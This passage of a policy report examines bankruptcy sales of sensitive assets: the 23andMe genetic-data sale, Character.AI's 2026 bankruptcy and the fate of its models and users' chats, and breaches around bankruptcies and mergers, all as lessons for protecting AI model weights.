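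### 23andMe: the breach and the auction

23andMe analysed customers' saliva to tell them about their ancestry and health risks. In 2023 hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million of its customers. They logged in to some accounts with passwords stolen from other websites, then used a feature that connects genetic relatives to collect data on many more people. They took family trees and health reports, but not raw DNA sequences, and offered data for sale, according to RTTNews' *23andMe Faulted for Lax Security in Profoundly Damaging 2023 Data Breach*. Regulators criticised the company's slow response to early warnings. WashU's *Richards serves as privacy ombudsman in 23andMe bankruptcy case* (2025) notes that many security experts believe the company could have avoided the breach.

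The lawsuits over the breach became perhaps the biggest strain on the company's finances, and it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion* of June 2025 gives the fullest account of the case. The main creditors were current and former customers affected by the breach. Apart from some insurance, their only obvious source of compensation was the sale of the business, which consisted largely of customers' genetic data.

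23andMe at first said it would not seek an ombudsman. It had a legal basis, because the Bankruptcy Code requires one only for a sale that conflicts with the privacy policy, as White and Williams' *Data for Sale* explains. Texas and the United States Trustee disagreed. Texas argued that it was unclear which of 22 amended policies applied to which customers, according to Mondaq's *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*. In April the company agreed to an ombudsman, and the United States Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. His task included investigating the buyer's security programme (Guerrini and McGuire, 2025).

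Seven bidders took part in the May auction, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company, came second with $146 million. TTAM then offered $305 million. 23andMe reopened the bidding in June, Regeneron declined to go higher, and TTAM won.

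Meanwhile, about 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts in the three months between the filing and the court hearing in June. About 13 million remained.

### The ombudsman's advice and the judge's answer

Richards filed his report two days before the final round of bidding. It was more than 200 pages long, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). He could not conclude with certainty that the sale fitted the company's privacy policies or would comply with state laws on genetic data. He drew partly on messages from worried customers, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*. The judge, Brian Walsh, called the report thorough and detailed but imposed few of the measures still in dispute.

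| What Richards recommended | How the judge responded |
|---|---|
| Ask each customer to consent before transferring their data | Refused: customers' position would barely change, and the deal might collapse |
| Or let the buyer hold the data but not use it until the customer consents | Refused for the same reasons |
| Or at least notify customers and tell them they can delete their data | The company and TTAM had agreed to send notices |
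| Bar the buyer from using data against customers' best interests | Refused: nobody existed to interpret or enforce the duty, and legislatures could create one |
| Limit how long the buyer keeps dead customers' data | Commended to TTAM, but not required |

The judge doubted that the Bankruptcy Code had required an ombudsman. In every version of its main privacy statement since 2007, 23andMe had told customers that it might sell their data along with the business. A separate notice for Californians had once included, in bold type, the sentence "we do not sell your Personal Information", but the company removed it in December 2022. The judge held that only the policy in force when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy counted.

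More than 30 states and the District of Columbia had objected to 23andMe's sale. Most settled or dropped their opposition, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to argue that their laws required each customer's express consent. 23andMe replied that state law could not block a sale that its privacy policy allowed. The judge disagreed. He reasoned that bankruptcy does not generally free a seller from laws that restrict transfers, because otherwise a debtor could ignore the laws on selling firearms, controlled substances and human organs.

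The states still lost, because of how the lawyers had arranged the sale. 23andMe would move the data into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The judge decided that the state laws did not require customers' consent for the move and did not cover a change in the subsidiary's ownership. He added that the company could reach the same result without consent through a reorganisation plan. That route might cost about $20 million more and would leave out TTAM's extra privacy commitments.

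### What the buyer had to accept

TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data at any time. It also promised not to share personal data with insurers, to accept limits on future mergers and sales, to pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring and to set up a privacy advisory board. It offered jobs to all of 23andMe's employees.

The court made the main commitments binding in its *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025). TTAM took the assets "free and clear" of old claims, but under the order customer data remains subject to the privacy policies and must have appropriate security controls. The order also records the parties' assurance that, at the time of transfer, the data would not move, nobody new would gain access, and TTAM would use the same staff and cybersecurity systems.

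California appealed, but the court refused to pause the sale, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs*. The sale closed in July 2025. Regulators still have some power over the new owner, TTAM. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, argues that California's attorney general has ample authority to examine TTAM's plans under the state's genetic privacy law. But such laws generally cover only companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers, according to a submission to a U.S. Senate hearing.

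In *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) expect more such sales and consider existing protection inadequate. The Don't Sell My DNA Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would add genetic information to the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personal data and require customers' consent before a debtor sells it. Congress could in principle add other sensitive assets to the Code too, such as the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

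### What carries over to weights

The most useful precedent for model weights is that a buyer can be held to the seller's promises even in a "free and clear" sale. A court could approve the sale of a model on condition that the buyer keeps the existing limits on access, retains the security team and never publishes the weights. The 23andMe order contains close equivalents of the first two conditions.

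But regulators had bargaining power in these cases because the companies had made promises to consumers or state laws protected the data. A developer's safety policy would give them less. The FTC might argue that a developer deceived its customers by promising to guard its weights and then selling them to a careless buyer. It would have to show that the promise mattered to those customers, and many would care more about the model's price and quality. Developers also revise these policies, and a company in trouble could drop such a promise before it files for bankruptcy.

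A state law on weights would be a firmer basis. By Judge Walsh's reasoning, a law that let only qualified holders receive certain models would normally apply to a bankrupt seller too. It would need to cover changes of ownership as well as transfers of the file, or a developer could put the weights in a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary. A general duty to handle weights safely might not be enough, because the judge read 28 U.S.C. 959(b), which makes debtors follow state law, as covering how they run their property but not a sale of the business.

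The special procedure itself does almost nothing to control the sale of weights, because it protects identifiable people. Suppose an estate is selling both a list of 10,000 customers' names and email addresses and a model that contains no personal data but can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer had promised not to share customer data, selling the list could require an ombudsman, but selling the model never would.

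Many AI companies also hold users' chats and account details, so their bankruptcies may well involve an ombudsman, whose statutory job would still be to advise on privacy. Some models can reproduce personal details from their training data, which might bring the weights themselves under the privacy rules, but Spencer Fane considers it unsettled how an ombudsman should assess data that only shapes a model's answers. Even if the rules cover the weights, removing the personal details would satisfy them without making the model less dangerous.

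A judge worried about a model might instead appoint an *examiner*, an independent investigator with a broader remit. The United States Trustee suggested one as an alternative in the 23andMe case. An examiner could report on a bidder's security, but the Code does not require the judge to reject a bidder whose security is inadequate.

The 1.9 million people who left 23andMe could each remove their own data without the judge's help. People whom leaked model weights might harm have no similar remedy, because they don't know they are at risk and have no right to delete the weights.

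Even for personal data, enforcement is weak after a sale. Judge Walsh wrote that there was "nothing a court can do to ensure that customer data will be protected" once a deal closes, beyond leaving the buyer exposed to regulators and lawsuits. The *Harvard Law Review* note found no public sign that the FTC actively monitors whether buyers keep to the conditions of a sale. TTAM was also unusually easy to trust to keep such conditions, because its founder had run 23andMe for years and it planned to keep the staff and systems. A bidder who wanted only a model's weights file would have no such history with the developer and no plan to keep its staff and systems.

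## What happened to Character.AI's models in its 2026 bankruptcy?

Character.AI is a chatbot app where people talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Its developer, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. A newly formed subsidiary of an investment firm has since won an auction for the app and its AI models. As of early December, the sale is still pending, and Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider it on 7 and 8 December.

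Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. By October 2026 the app had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that a chatbot had exploited her son and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigating the company. In 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and it later settled the mother's case.

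The models for sale are probably adapted versions of public ones. After its founders left, Character.AI stopped developing its own models and relied on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The company discloses that it trains models on users' conversations, as Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The dispute is about what the adapted models learned from those users, many of them children. Because anyone can download the open base models, the case is little guide to how a court would treat weights with dangerous capabilities.

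### A company with money but few staff

Character.AI reported more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It had about $59.4 million in the bank. The $50 million is a minimum, and lawsuits could add to it, so the company may still be unable to pay everyone. But unlike many bankrupt companies, it had enough cash to keep paying for security and monitoring for a while.

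In the weeks around Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, 66 of its 86 full-time employees accepted jobs at Disney, which was about to bid for a licence to its technology. Eighteen remained on the payroll, including six on the platform safety team, and the company expected only eight of the 18 to stay through the case. These figures come from court papers described in Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026), a report for the marketing trade site PPC Land. The platform had 12 million monthly users, or about two million for each safety employee. It is unclear who was left to guard the model weights, which is a different job from keeping the platform safe.

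On 13 October the company asked the court for permission to pay up to $2.5 million of old bills from suppliers it said it could not replace. These suppliers included the cloud companies that store its data and run its platform, and vendors of safety services. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that losing them could wipe out the data. The company also asked the judge to restate the automatic stay for suppliers and creditors worldwide, because a foreign cloud provider unfamiliar with US bankruptcy might otherwise suspend an account without realising that US law forbids it.

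Such payments help keep the servers and automated safety filters running, but permission to pay a supplier doesn't oblige the company to keep any particular level of human review. The planned closing date of 31 December is 80 days after the filing, and the company told the court that it would probably shut down its operations after a sale. Its remaining safety staff therefore had good reason to look for other jobs while the app was still serving millions of people.

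### Disney's bid for a licence

Disney signed a transition services agreement with Character.AI on 18 September, before the bankruptcy began, according to the court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and had paid $7.5 million by mid-October. The company's banker contacted 28 other potential buyers and got one unusable offer, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. The banker blamed the lawsuits and investigations for the lack of interest.

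In an agreement dated 13 October, Disney offered $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of its intellectual property, which the company could still sell or license to others. Disney became the stalking horse bidder for this package, which excluded the app, the brand and the users' accounts. Disney could therefore use the technology, with help from the people who had built it, without taking over an app under investigation.

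If nobody had wanted the rest, the company would have had to wind down the app and decide what to do with the models and chats. The trustee's options for unwanted property, including abandonment, would then have been relevant to a real set of weights.

### The states' conditions and the contract

On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. They worried that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That month the states set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data.

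The United States Trustee took a similar position in late October and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The Trustee called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that a Character.AI chatbot, when asked, had promised to keep conversations confidential. The states supported the request and said it was unclear whether the company meant to sell the whole platform, as Rijo (2026) reported in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*.

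At a hearing on 30 October the judge indicated that he would overrule the objections to the bidding rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. The next day the company filed a template contract for bidders for the assets outside Disney's licence. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the template contained none of the states' nine conditions. The buyer would take everything "as is", and under the template, investigations by attorneys general would not count as a serious problem with the business. Any protection for users would have to come from elsewhere, most likely the judge's order approving the sale.

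### A bidder formed the day before

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the stalking horse bidder for everything outside the Disney deal. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. It would receive $350,000 if the deal fell through in specified circumstances, such as if a rival won the auction.

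Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026) reports that the schedule of assets included all of the company's AI models and weights, the website and apps, users' account information and chats, advertising data, the brand and nine patents. A separate list covered 55 contracts the buyer would take over.

The signed contract followed on 16 November. It covered users in more detail than the template did, adding formal statements by the company about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with the states. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that these statements expire when the sale closes. A buyer that later found one to be false therefore could not normally rely on it to recover money from the company. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after closing.

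The contract also set requirements for the judge's order:

- It must let the data move without further consent from anyone.
- It must find that the buyer isn't liable for users' interactions with the app before the sale.
- It must not impose obligations that the buyer hasn't accepted.

The last requirement helps the buyer resist the states' conditions, because the buyer may be entitled to walk away if the judge imposes them. A judge who thinks the conditions are necessary has to weigh them against the risk of losing the sale, much as Judge Walsh did when he declined to require customers' consent in the 23andMe case.

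### The ombudsman and the November objection

The United States Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, 13 days before the auction. The general deadline for objections to the sale was the day of her appointment. In Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), Oregon's attorney general welcomed the appointment as a safeguard for users' chats.

The ombudsman's task may extend beyond chat logs. According to North Carolina's attorney general, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court's order covers sales of "AI-related assets and platform operations" as well as users' accounts, chats and other private data. She could reasonably use that wording to ask whether the models can reproduce what users told them. But her advice concerns consumer privacy, so she would find it harder to object that a model manipulates users or that the buyer might remove its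 safety filters.

On 20 November a group of attorneys general that had grown to 42 objected to the proposed sale. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). It included users' chats, among them sexual exchanges between AI characters and children, and conversations about self-harm or eating disorders with "therapist" characters. It also included profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged.

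Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that, according to the states, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The states also quoted the policy's assurance, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They asked the judge to exclude from the sale certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them.

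On 24 November the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, on condition that the company reveal its backer. The company had tried to keep this secret, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. To judge whether a buyer can be trusted with weights, a court would need to know who owns it, who will run the servers, how many people will have access and what security experience they have.

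### What the auction changed

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is nearly two and a half times the opening offer. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million. If Smirks and Pangs doesn't complete the purchase, another bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, is entitled to buy the platform.

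The buyer will not receive accounts of under-18 users "or their associated data", a concession to the states that the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The table compares the new terms with the November deal.

| Asset or duty | November deal | Terms announced on 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' accounts and chats | Go to the buyer | Go to the buyer |
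| Under-18s' accounts and chats | Go to the buyer | Stay with the bankrupt company |
| AI models | Go to the buyer | Go to the buyer, with no stated exception |
| Privacy and safety after closing | No commitment in the contract | The company says the buyer will maintain its "high safety and privacy standards" |

The exclusion depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. If a child gave a false birthdate and the company's age checks didn't catch it, the account would count as an adult's and go to the buyer. Users and regulators may also have no way to enforce the statement about standards unless the final contract or the judge's order includes it. In the 23andMe sale, the court's order made the buyer's main privacy commitments binding.

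### Do models trained on children's chats still move?

Under the announced terms, any Character.AI models trained on under-18s' chats appear to be part of the sale. The sale includes the AI models but excludes under-18s' accounts and associated data. Counting a model trained on a child's chats as "associated data" would be an unusual reading, and the company has not suggested it.

Nobody has publicly established which models, if any, the company trained on minors' chats, but there is reason to suspect that it trained some on them. The company says it trains on users' interactions, and it had many young users. According to Law360, Kentucky's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the company used children's data in training without disclosing this. The suit also alleges that it failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, according to Jones.

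The states give two reasons for excluding such models. The first is privacy. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone may be able to extract them, so deleting a child's chat log doesn't prove that the chat is gone. The second is that if the company had no right to use the chats, it shouldn't be able to sell the improvements they produced, even if the model memorised nothing. Jones makes both points and argues that the judge should pause the sale until somebody has worked out how the company built each model.

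The company replies that critics have misdescribed the deal. It says the buyer is taking over a working platform, and that users' information goes with it so that they can still open their accounts and read their old chats. Its announcement denies that the deal is "a sale of user data to a data buyer".

This answer is fairly persuasive for adults' chats. Toysmart's settlement with the FTC also favoured a buyer that took the whole business over one that wanted only the customer list, and many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. The answer is much less persuasive for models trained on children's chats. The children's accounts aren't being transferred, so nobody needs those models to give children access to their histories. The company could still argue that adult users like the characters as they are and that replacing the models would spoil the product, but that commercial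 argument doesn't address the claim that the company had no right to the training data.

According to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. This helps the states because, if the records are good, an independent expert could identify which models were trained on minors' chats. For those models, the buyer could start again from the public base model and train only on chats it may lawfully use. That should cost far less than building a model from nothing, though it would take engineers, and most of the company's staff have gone to Disney.

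The records may also be incomplete. A child with an adult account would appear in them as an adult, and the company described them to the buyer as accurate only "in material respects". An expert might therefore be able to identify models that certainly used children's chats, but not be able to confirm that the others did not.

### Model deletion orders

The states supported their request with two cases in which the FTC obtained a *model deletion order*, which requires a company to destroy a model it built with improperly obtained data. Jones describes what each order covered:

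| Company | Data at issue | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, maker of a photo app | Biometric information from users of the app | Models and algorithms built using that information |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Personal information from children under 13, collected through the Kurbo programme | Specified children's data, and models or algorithms built using the children's personal information |

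The Kurbo order is the closer precedent because it concerned children, though it has an age limit. An order with the same wording would cover a Character.AI model trained on the chats of a 12-year-old, but not one trained only on the chats of 16-year-olds. The 2.1 million accounts registered to minors include users up to 17, so the Kurbo order supports only part of what the states want. For older teenagers, the states would need another basis, such as state consumer protection law or the sensitivity of the chats.

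In another respect, the wording is very broad. Suppose the company trained a model on chats from 500,000 accounts, of which 2,000, or 0.4%, belonged to children under 13. Read literally, an order like Kurbo's would require the company to destroy the whole model, because it used those children's information to build it. A company would call this disproportionate. Regulators could reply that nobody can remove 0.4% of a trained model, and that setting a minimum share would let companies use unlawful data as long as they mixed in enough data from other people.

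Both orders came from settlements with companies the FTC had accused of breaking the law, so neither case shows that a court would order deletion over a company's objection. Neither company was in bankruptcy, so no creditors were in court arguing that the models should be sold to repay them.

A bankruptcy judge could get a similar result in several ways, some much easier than others. The simplest is to approve the sale without the disputed models. The judge already decides which assets may be sold and on what terms, and can reject part of a deal without finding that the company broke the law. The buyer might then pay less or withdraw.

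The judge could also approve the sale on condition that the buyer retrain or delete particular models by a set date. The app would keep running in the meantime, but the November contract lets the buyer reject obligations it hasn't agreed to. The states would probably have to negotiate the condition with the buyer first, as they did with RadioShack's buyer.

Ordering the company to destroy the models would be the hardest option. Somebody would have to prove that it had obtained the data unlawfully, which the families' and states' lawsuits have not yet done, and a two-day sale hearing leaves little time to prove it. The company could agree to delete the models, as Toysmart eventually did with its customer list, but creditors would probably object unless someone compensated them.

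The FTC or a state could also seek a deletion order in its own case against the company, because the automatic stay doesn't stop regulators from enforcing consumer protection law. The regulator would need to act before the sale closes to be sure of reaching every copy. After the sale, it would have to pursue the buyer as well, and the buyer would cite the "free and clear" order. That order might not protect the buyer for long if it kept using a model built on unlawful data, because its own use would be a new act.

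European regulators could also get involved, because the app has users around the world. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, says a company that used personal data unlawfully might have to delete the resulting model. Jones urges European authorities to examine any transfer of models or data that their law covers.

Exclusion therefore seems the most realistic outcome for the states, with a negotiated duty to retrain as the main alternative. A serious weakness of exclusion is that it keeps a model from the buyer but leaves the weights with the bankrupt company until somebody deletes them.

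### Who could hold the technology afterwards

If the judge approves both deals, at least three companies will have rights in Character.AI's technology, but only the main buyer is clearly due to receive a copy of the weights.

| Company | Its rights | Does it get weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs | Ownership of the platform and AI models | Yes, the November asset schedule lists them |
| Disney | Non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some intellectual property | Unconfirmed |
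| Google | Licence from a 2024 deal | Unconfirmed |

Octave Fund I, a venture fund that Octave Advisors manages, owns Smirks and Pangs, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). The fund could later resell the platform, or the weights alone. The judge's order could limit such a resale, as RadioShack's settlement did for customer data.

It is harder to tell whether Disney has or will get the models. A licence to intellectual property might cover patents, software or weights, and the company's announcement refers only to "certain" property. If the licence covers models, Disney probably already has their weights or expects to receive them, because a permanent licence to a model would be of little use without a copy. If it covers only code and patents, the 66 former Character.AI employees could help Disney build something similar from public models.

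Google got its rights in a separate deal two years before the bankruptcy. A parent suing both Google and Character.AI told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Google "now holds licensing rights for the technology", but did not mention weights. Because Character.AI moved to open models after its founders left, Google's licence may mostly cover older models that Character.AI built itself. Those models could also be part of the sale, if Character.AI kept them.

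These licences limit what the states can achieve by opposing the sale to Smirks and Pangs. If Disney or Google already has a copy of a model trained on children's chats, keeping that model out of the platform sale won't affect their copies. To reach those copies, the states would also need a term in Disney's licence and a separate case against Google. Before approving either deal, the judge could order an inventory of every copy and its holder, which would show whether Disney or Google has such a model.

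After the sale closes, the bankrupt company will still hold the under-18 accounts and chats, along with any models the judge excludes. By then it may have eight employees or fewer, and it expects to shut down. Some of the chats may be evidence in lawsuits, which could prevent the company from deleting them. Somebody would then have to store them securely, control access and pay the cloud bill until the lawsuits end. The sale order could name that person and set aside part of the $24.7 million for the work.

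## Are companies in turmoil breached more often?

Statistics only partly support the suspicion that companies in turmoil are breached more often. US hospitals report about twice as many data breaches around a merger as hospitals that merge later, but companies short of money appear in records of cyberattacks less often than others. Several well-known break-ins happened around a bankruptcy or a merger, one of them within hours of the filing. A company with eight employees or fewer, as Character.AI may soon be, also looks like an easy target for hackers.

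### Four break-ins

Two of the cases below involved a *SIM swap*, in which criminals get a phone company to move someone's number to a phone they control. They then receive any login codes texted to that number.

| Company | When the attackers got in | Method | What they took | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | 11–12 November 2022, within hours of its bankruptcy filing | Probably a SIM swap | About $432 million in crypto-assets | Many employees could each move funds alone |
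| Kroll, claims agent in three bankruptcies | 19 August 2023 | SIM swap | Creditors' contact details and holdings | Login checks that relied on a phone number |
| Nortel, a telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2009 | 2000 or earlier | Stolen passwords of seven executives | Research reports, business plans, emails | Clean-up after the discovery in 2004 |
| Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought in 2016 | 2014 | Hidden code that gave remote access | About 339 million guest records | Monitoring of powerful accounts and databases |

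### FTX's keys and the first night

In practice, crypto-assets belong to whoever has the *private key*, a secret number that authorises transfers. No bank can reverse a transfer. TechTarget's *FTX bankruptcy filing highlights security failures* summarises a report to the bankruptcy court in which FTX's new managers described how the company had kept its keys. FTX had no dedicated security staff. Two senior executives looked after security while also running software development, where they were under pressure to move fast. Nearly all the assets were in wallets connected to the internet, and FTX kept the keys to billions of dollars' worth in its Amazon cloud account. Any of the many employees with access to that store, or to the company's password vault, could take certain keys and transfer the assets alone.

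The Block reports that FTX kept the keys to more than $100 million in Ethereum assets unencrypted on a server and had no backup for many keys. A few wallets needed several keys to approve a transfer, but Blockworks' *New report shows ‘chaos’ during FTX hack last November* says FTX stored all the keys to each of those wallets in one place. A thief who got into that place could give every approval. A rule that two people must approve any copying of model weights would fail in the same way if one password vault held both people's credentials.

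John Ray, a specialist in corporate failures, became FTX's chief executive early on 11 November and first authorised the bankruptcy filings. Within hours, somebody began emptying the company's wallets. Staff found out only when a restructuring adviser alerted them, according to CryptoGlobe (2023). They spent the night trying to work out which wallets existed and where the keys were, so they could move the remaining funds.

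They asked BitGo, a company that stores crypto-assets offline, to set up new wallets, and BitGo said this would take about 30 minutes. Unchained reports that in the meantime Kumanan Ramanathan, an adviser to FTX, set up a wallet on a small hardware device of his own, received around half a billion dollars on it, and called the police in case somebody tried to steal the device. FTX moved the assets to BitGo the next morning. A former employee believed the company would otherwise have lost significantly more. Ray told Congress in *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022) that FTX had secured over $1 billion by December.

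When FTX collapsed, outsiders could not easily tell stolen assets from those moved for safekeeping. Fortune (2022) reported that about $662 million left FTX in 24 hours, but the company later counted only $432 million as stolen. According to Blockworks' *White Hat v. Black Hat*, the securities regulator in the Bahamas, where part of FTX was based, had ordered assets moved to its own wallet for safekeeping. FTX's lawyers suggested that the founders had made unauthorised transfers at the Bahamian government's direction. An AI developer could face the same confusion if its staff, a regulator and a thief all copied weights on the same night. The logs would show several large transfers, and somebody would have to know which ones had been approved.

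Many people first suspected an insider of the FTX theft. *Mystery solved* (Roberts, 2024) cites an FBI affidavit and security experts who instead blamed a SIM-swapping gang that impersonated a female executive. A US indictment unsealed around the same time accuses three people of SIM swapping. It doesn't name the company that lost over $400 million, but KrebsOnSecurity (2024) found every indication that it was FTX.

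The timing suggests that the thieves picked the day deliberately. FTX was founded in 2019, so if its controls were this poor throughout, they could have robbed it on any of more than a thousand earlier days. A theft on a random day would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling on the day of the bankruptcy filing. The thieves may have expected confusion, or they may have hurried because FTX was about to move its assets offline. In either case, the bankruptcy explains the timing of the theft much better than it explains FTX's poor controls.

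### Kroll and the new holders of data

A bankruptcy also brings in outside firms that need some of the debtor's data. Kroll, an advisory firm, handled creditors' claims against the bankrupt cryptocurrency companies FTX, BlockFi and Genesis. In August 2023 a hacker took over a Kroll employee's T-Mobile phone number, The Record reports. The hacker used the number to get past Kroll's multi-factor authentication and into files stored in the cloud, according to SC Media.

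In its *Notice of Data Breach/Steps to Protect Your Cryptocurrency and FTX Claim*, Kroll warned FTX's creditors that the hacker might have their data. The files included names, home addresses, phone numbers and the size of each person's holdings, which criminals could use to pick out the richest targets. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that some creditors received fake emails in FTX's name on the day they heard about the breach. It also reported that hijacking a T-Mobile number cost about $1,500 on average.

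Kroll was not in financial trouble and FTX's own systems were unaffected, so the breach doesn't show that struggling companies attract hackers. But Kroll would not have held this data if the three companies had stayed in business. A claims agent for an AI developer would not need the weights. A lender's valuer, a bidder's engineers or a firm that stores assets for the estate might ask for them, and the weights would then be only as secure as the least secure firm holding them.

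### Nortel and Starwood: attackers already inside

In the other two cases, the attackers got in before the upheaval. A 2012 *Wall Street Journal* report described the Nortel intrusion, relying largely on Brian Shields, who had led the company's internal investigation. The attackers, who seemed to be working from China, had access from at least 2000, when Nortel was one of the most valuable companies in Canada. They logged in with executives' passwords, including the chief executive's. Nortel discovered this in 2004 and, according to Shields, did little except change the passwords. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2009 and sold its businesses without telling prospective buyers about the intrusion.

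Starwood's attackers had been inside its reservation system for over a year when Marriott announced in November 2015 that it would buy the company. Marriott completed the purchase in September 2016 and kept the old system running. Marriott did not notice the intrusion until September 2018, when a security tool flagged an unusual database query. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Marriott £18.4 million for failing to protect the data. Marriott said it had been able to make only limited checks on Starwood's systems before the purchase.

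These attackers got in before the merger, so it didn't cause the breach, but they kept their access for two years under the new owner. A company that buys a developer could also inherit an intruder who has already copied the weights. If the seller kept its old logs, the buyer might discover this by checking them before the purchase.

### The evidence from hospital mergers

The most detailed statistical evidence comes from *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023). Hospitals are useful to study because US law requires them to report breaches of patient data. Clement combined a database of hospital mergers from 2009 to 2022 (880 in the full sample) with breach reports from 2010 to 2022. The study covers a two-year window around each merger, from one year before the parties signed the final deal to one year after.

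Clement compared merging hospitals with hospitals that, in the same period, were still at least two years away from their own mergers. Comparing them with all other hospitals could mislead, because hospitals that merge may differ from those that never do.

| Breaches reported | Hospitals whose merger is at least two years away | Hospitals in the merger window |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 3.2% | 6.1% |
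| Hacking, both years | 0.52% | 2.60% |
| Hacking, year before signing | 0.14% | 1.41% |
| Hacking, year after signing | 0.38% | 1.19% |
| Lost, stolen or misused records, with no outside attacker | 2.70% | 3.46% |

After adjusting for hospitals' size, profitability and other differences, Clement estimates that a merger adds 4.2 percentage points to the chance of a breach. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Nearly all the increase comes from hacking. The rise in breaches without an outside attacker is too small to distinguish from chance.

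More than half the rise in hacking comes before the deal is signed, when the two hospitals can't yet have started joining their computer systems. Clement attributes this to publicity, because hackers learn from news of a merger that a hospital has money or will soon belong to someone who does. Other possibilities raised in the study include a technology chief who expects to lose the job and stops fixing problems, or visits by outside auditors that give hackers a chance to steal credentials. After signing, the most likely cause is connecting two incompatible systems and moving data, access rights and keys between them.

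The increase is unlikely to be only a result of hospitals reporting more breaches when lawyers are examining them for a deal. Clement finds that ransomware, which is hard to hide because it stops a hospital from working, accounts for over a third of the rise before signing. Reports also don't jump suddenly as the signing date approaches. However, Clement can't rule out that some hospitals delayed their reports.

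The American Hospital Association (2019), which represents hospitals, takes a more favourable view of mergers. It cites an investigation by ProPublica and a German broadcaster that found large health systems protected medical scans better. Both findings could be right, because a small hospital may be safer once it belongs to a large system with a proper security team but more at risk during the year or two it takes to join.

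Research on other industries is consistent with Clement's. In *From Convergence to Compromise*, Srinivas (2023) analysed 18 years of data on 5,072 US companies and found that mergers and acquisitions made breaches more likely. The effect was larger when the two companies were in different lines of business and when the deal got more media attention, which fits both of Clement's explanations. Srinivas also found fewer breaches after deals for more vulnerable companies, the opposite of what we would expect if hackers mainly looked for weak defences.

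*M&A and Cybersecurity Risk* found that companies with low cybersecurity risk were more likely to take part in mergers. Simply comparing merging companies with the rest would therefore tend to understate the risk that merging adds.

### Companies short of money

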